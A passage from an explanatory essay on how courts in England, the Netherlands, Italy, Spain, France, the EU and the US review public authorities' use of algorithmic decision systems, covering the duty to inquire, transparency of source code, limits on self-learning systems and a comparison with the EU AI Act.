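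The main obstacle is that English courts rarely intervene. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, and that the missing information was so important that the decision was irrational without it. Showing that more inquiries would have been sensible is not enough. The duty to inquire is more demanding where an authority has wide discretion, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Balajigari* (2019). There, the Home Office had accused migrants of dishonesty because the incomes on their visa applications and tax returns did not match.

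Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer review if the system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the standard can already handle such cases. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability can become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

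Suppose the hypothetical benefits office asked its supplier how accurate the model was, was told "94.6%" and asked nothing more. If caseworkers check every flagged claim before they touch a payment, the office relies little on the flag, and Huq's duty would probably require no more. If the office withholds payment from everyone flagged, it should have found out that only 30% of flags are right, because the other 420 people wrongly lose their payments. A judge might find that no reasonable authority would have stopped at 94.6%. Another might think that a small council without a statistician could reasonably trust such a high figure. Craig's stricter review would change the outcome before the second judge. Huq's version is easier for a court to adopt, since it leaves the test unchanged.

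The Court of Appeal has already required this kind of inquiry under the UK's equality legislation. In *Bridges* (2020), it held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not checking for itself whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but that did not excuse the police. A council using a secret fraud score would face the same difficulty. Sales suggests that a duty like the one in *Tameside* could include a reasonable examination of the risk of bias. *AI in local decision-making*, a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable those inputs are.

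An individual caseworker can't investigate a model while deciding a claim. Sales would have courts ask whether the human decision-maker considered four things:

- whether the input factors have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision;
- how accurate the system is in live use;
- how much the factors outside the system matter;
- how uncertain any causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

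The office would have to investigate these points centrally, repeat the work when the model changes and give its caseworkers the results. Huq's argument would also apply to the British barring service, which would have to find out how often its summary tool leaves out something important.

### Calculations that people must be able to check

Several European courts have dealt with programs that applied rules instead of predicting behaviour. Dutch authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project would deposit on protected nature areas, and used the results to grant permits to livestock farms. Environmental groups challenged some of these permits. In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, warned that such a program can be a black box to the people affected, leaving them unable to check the basis for a decision.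 It held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. Officials can therefore rely on an AERIUS calculation to justify a permit only if the government has already published this information.

In Italy, an algorithm assigned newly hired teachers to schools under a 2015 reform. Some got jobs in distant provinces and at a level of school they had not preferred. The Council of State ruled in April 2019 (judgment 2270) that the algorithm was an administrative rule in mathematical form. People therefore had to be able to find out who had designed it, how it decided, and what data and priorities it used, and judges had to be able to review it fully. In December 2019 (judgment 8472), the court added that a human must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it, and that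 the algorithm must not discriminate. It also held that the supplier's wish for confidentiality did not justify keeping the algorithm secret.

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, covers AI in public administration generally. Under Article 14, authorities may use AI only to support their decisions, and must ensure that people can find out how it works and trace its use. The official remains solely responsible for the decision. Authorities must also take technical, organisational and training measures. But the law gives officials no personal right to information from the supplier, so they could take the blame for a system they don't understand. In the courts, under Article 15, only the judge may interpret the law, assess evidence and make the decision.

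The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), a Spanish Supreme Court judgment, ended a seven-year dispute over the source code of BOSCO. Electricity companies use this program to check whether applicants qualify for a discount for vulnerable consumers. According to the judgment, a transparency foundation asked for the program's specification, test results and source code in 2018. The transparency regulator ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the regulator considered protected by intellectual property law.

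A lower court agreed in 2021. It reasoned that the benefit rules, not the software, determined whether a refusal was lawful, so applicants could challenge the refusal itself. The ministry had also handed over a description of what the program does and a set of test cases. The court's argument is reasonable for an individual applicant, who can compare their income with the legal limit without reading any code. But the foundation argued that BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require. A programming error recurs in every similar case, and most people who are refused never appeal.

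In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. According to Civio (2025), the foundation that won the case, the judges held that neither security nor intellectual property is an absolute limit on access. The court treated access to public information as an enforceable constitutional right. Wisner Glusko (2025) sees the ruling as consolidating algorithmic transparency in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*.

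The judgment lets outsiders look for errors, but it does not give an official or an applicant the reasons for a particular refusal. *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* (Quintana Carretero, 2026), a paper by the judge who wrote the judgment, separately describes reason-giving as a substantive requirement for automated decisions. Source code is also most useful for a program like BOSCO, in which people wrote the rules. The code of a trained fraud model would reveal little without its learned weights.

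### Systems that change their own criteria

France's Constitutional Council considered learning systems in decision 2018-765 DC, on a law that let authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The law's opponents argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so the authority would not know which rules it had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law because it contained safeguards:

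- The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main characteristics.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which cannot rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm must not process sensitive data.

The authority must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm processed their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for a decision. The same applies if the authority cannot explain how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. The EU Court of Justice was less strict in *Dun & Bradstreet*, where it left a regulator or court to weigh the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

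The duty to explain came from an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Its supporters wanted to stop authorities from making automatic decisions with algorithms they no longer controlled and could not explain, and gave deep learning as an example. The Council's ban is narrower, because a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules, even if no official can explain its results. The authority would still have to meet the duty to explain, which could rule out the network.

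The ban on fully automated decisions doesn't apply when a caseworker really decides, but French law requires disclosure even when an algorithm only helped with an individual decision. Etalab (2020), the French government's data office, lists what authorities must explain, including the data, their sources, and the parameters and weights applied to the person. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision that doesn't mention the algorithm has been void.

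The EU Court of Justice went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the screening of air passengers. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each member country, which compares it with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court upheld the scheme but severely limited it. Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the unit cannot use machine learning that changes the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

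The judges' second reason concerns officials directly. A member of the unit must review every match before the police receive it. If the system is opaque, it may be impossible to understand why it produced the match, which could make the review pointless. Passengers might also lose their right to an effective remedy, since they could not show that the result was discriminatory.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, reviewers must have clear, objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes and whether the system discriminates. They must record their review and cannot pass on a match that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the system disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's result. The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether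 to go to court. The judge must then be able to examine the criteria, the program and all the evidence, and the passenger must be able to examine them too unless state security is at stake.

The ban on self-learning systems is based on the wording of one directive, so it does not automatically cover benefits. The argument about opacity could apply more widely, including to models that never change after training. That argument is somewhat weaker for a benefits office, though, because a caseworker who can't understand a flag can still check the claim against payslips and letters, while someone reviewing an airline booking usually has much less to check.

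### Due process in the United States

In the US, people can challenge a government's use of a score under the constitutional right to due process. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't test the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check his own answers and the public records the tool had used.

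The court did restrict how judges can use the score. A Wisconsin judge may consider it, but it cannot determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. The report must also carry warnings, for instance that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. The score may still influence the sentence, since a judge who relied on it can usually find independent reasons for the same sentence.

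Houston's school district used a private company's algorithm to calculate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and dismissed some teachers with low scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the scores, so they could not check whether a data or programming error had led to a dismissal. In 2017 a federal judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but let their claim about fair procedure go to trial. The judge accepted that the company could keep its trade secrets, but reasoned that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

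The two cases are compatible if they differ in how much of the decision the official could justify without the score. The Wisconsin judge also had the facts of the crime and the defendant's criminal record. In Houston, the score itself could be the ground for dismissal. A flag would likewise be the ground for withholding payments if an office withheld them because of it.

### Compared with the AI Act

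These duties cover more systems than the AI Act does, but they usually take effect only after something has gone wrong.

| | Duties to give reasons and inquire | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any, including handwritten rules and tools exempted as minor | Mainly high-risk AI systems |
| When they apply | Now | From December 2027, or by August 2030 for many existing public-sector systems |
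| What the authority must justify | The decision, on the facts and the law | Under Article 86, it must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not show that the decision was right |
| Duties on the supplier | None directly | Testing, documentation and a design that allows oversight |
| Who usually enforces them | A court, after someone challenges a decision | A regulator, which can act without waiting for a lawsuit |
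| Usual result of a breach | The court cancels the decision, and the authority often decides again | The regulator can require changes to the system or restrict its use |

The duties to give reasons and to inquire suit the Dutch benefits scandal better than the AI Act does in one respect, because they also cover rules written by people, such as the one that labelled some indebted parents as grossly negligent. But these duties already existed in the Netherlands at the time and did not prevent the scandal.

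In England, a claimant normally has to apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at most, which leaves little time to investigate a model the claimant may not know about. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps in a "patchy and confused" legal landscape leave some without redress.

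Sales proposes several changes that judges could make without new legislation. They could extend the deadline more readily when a case concerns an automated system, and require the authority to disclose how the system works before the claim begins. If there are signs of a systemic fault, they could make the authority explain the system's results beyond the individual case. Judges might still hesitate to cancel thousands of past decisions, or to force an authority to scrap an expensive system that generally works. For most people, the sum at stake is also too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, such as one month's benefit lost because of another household's address.
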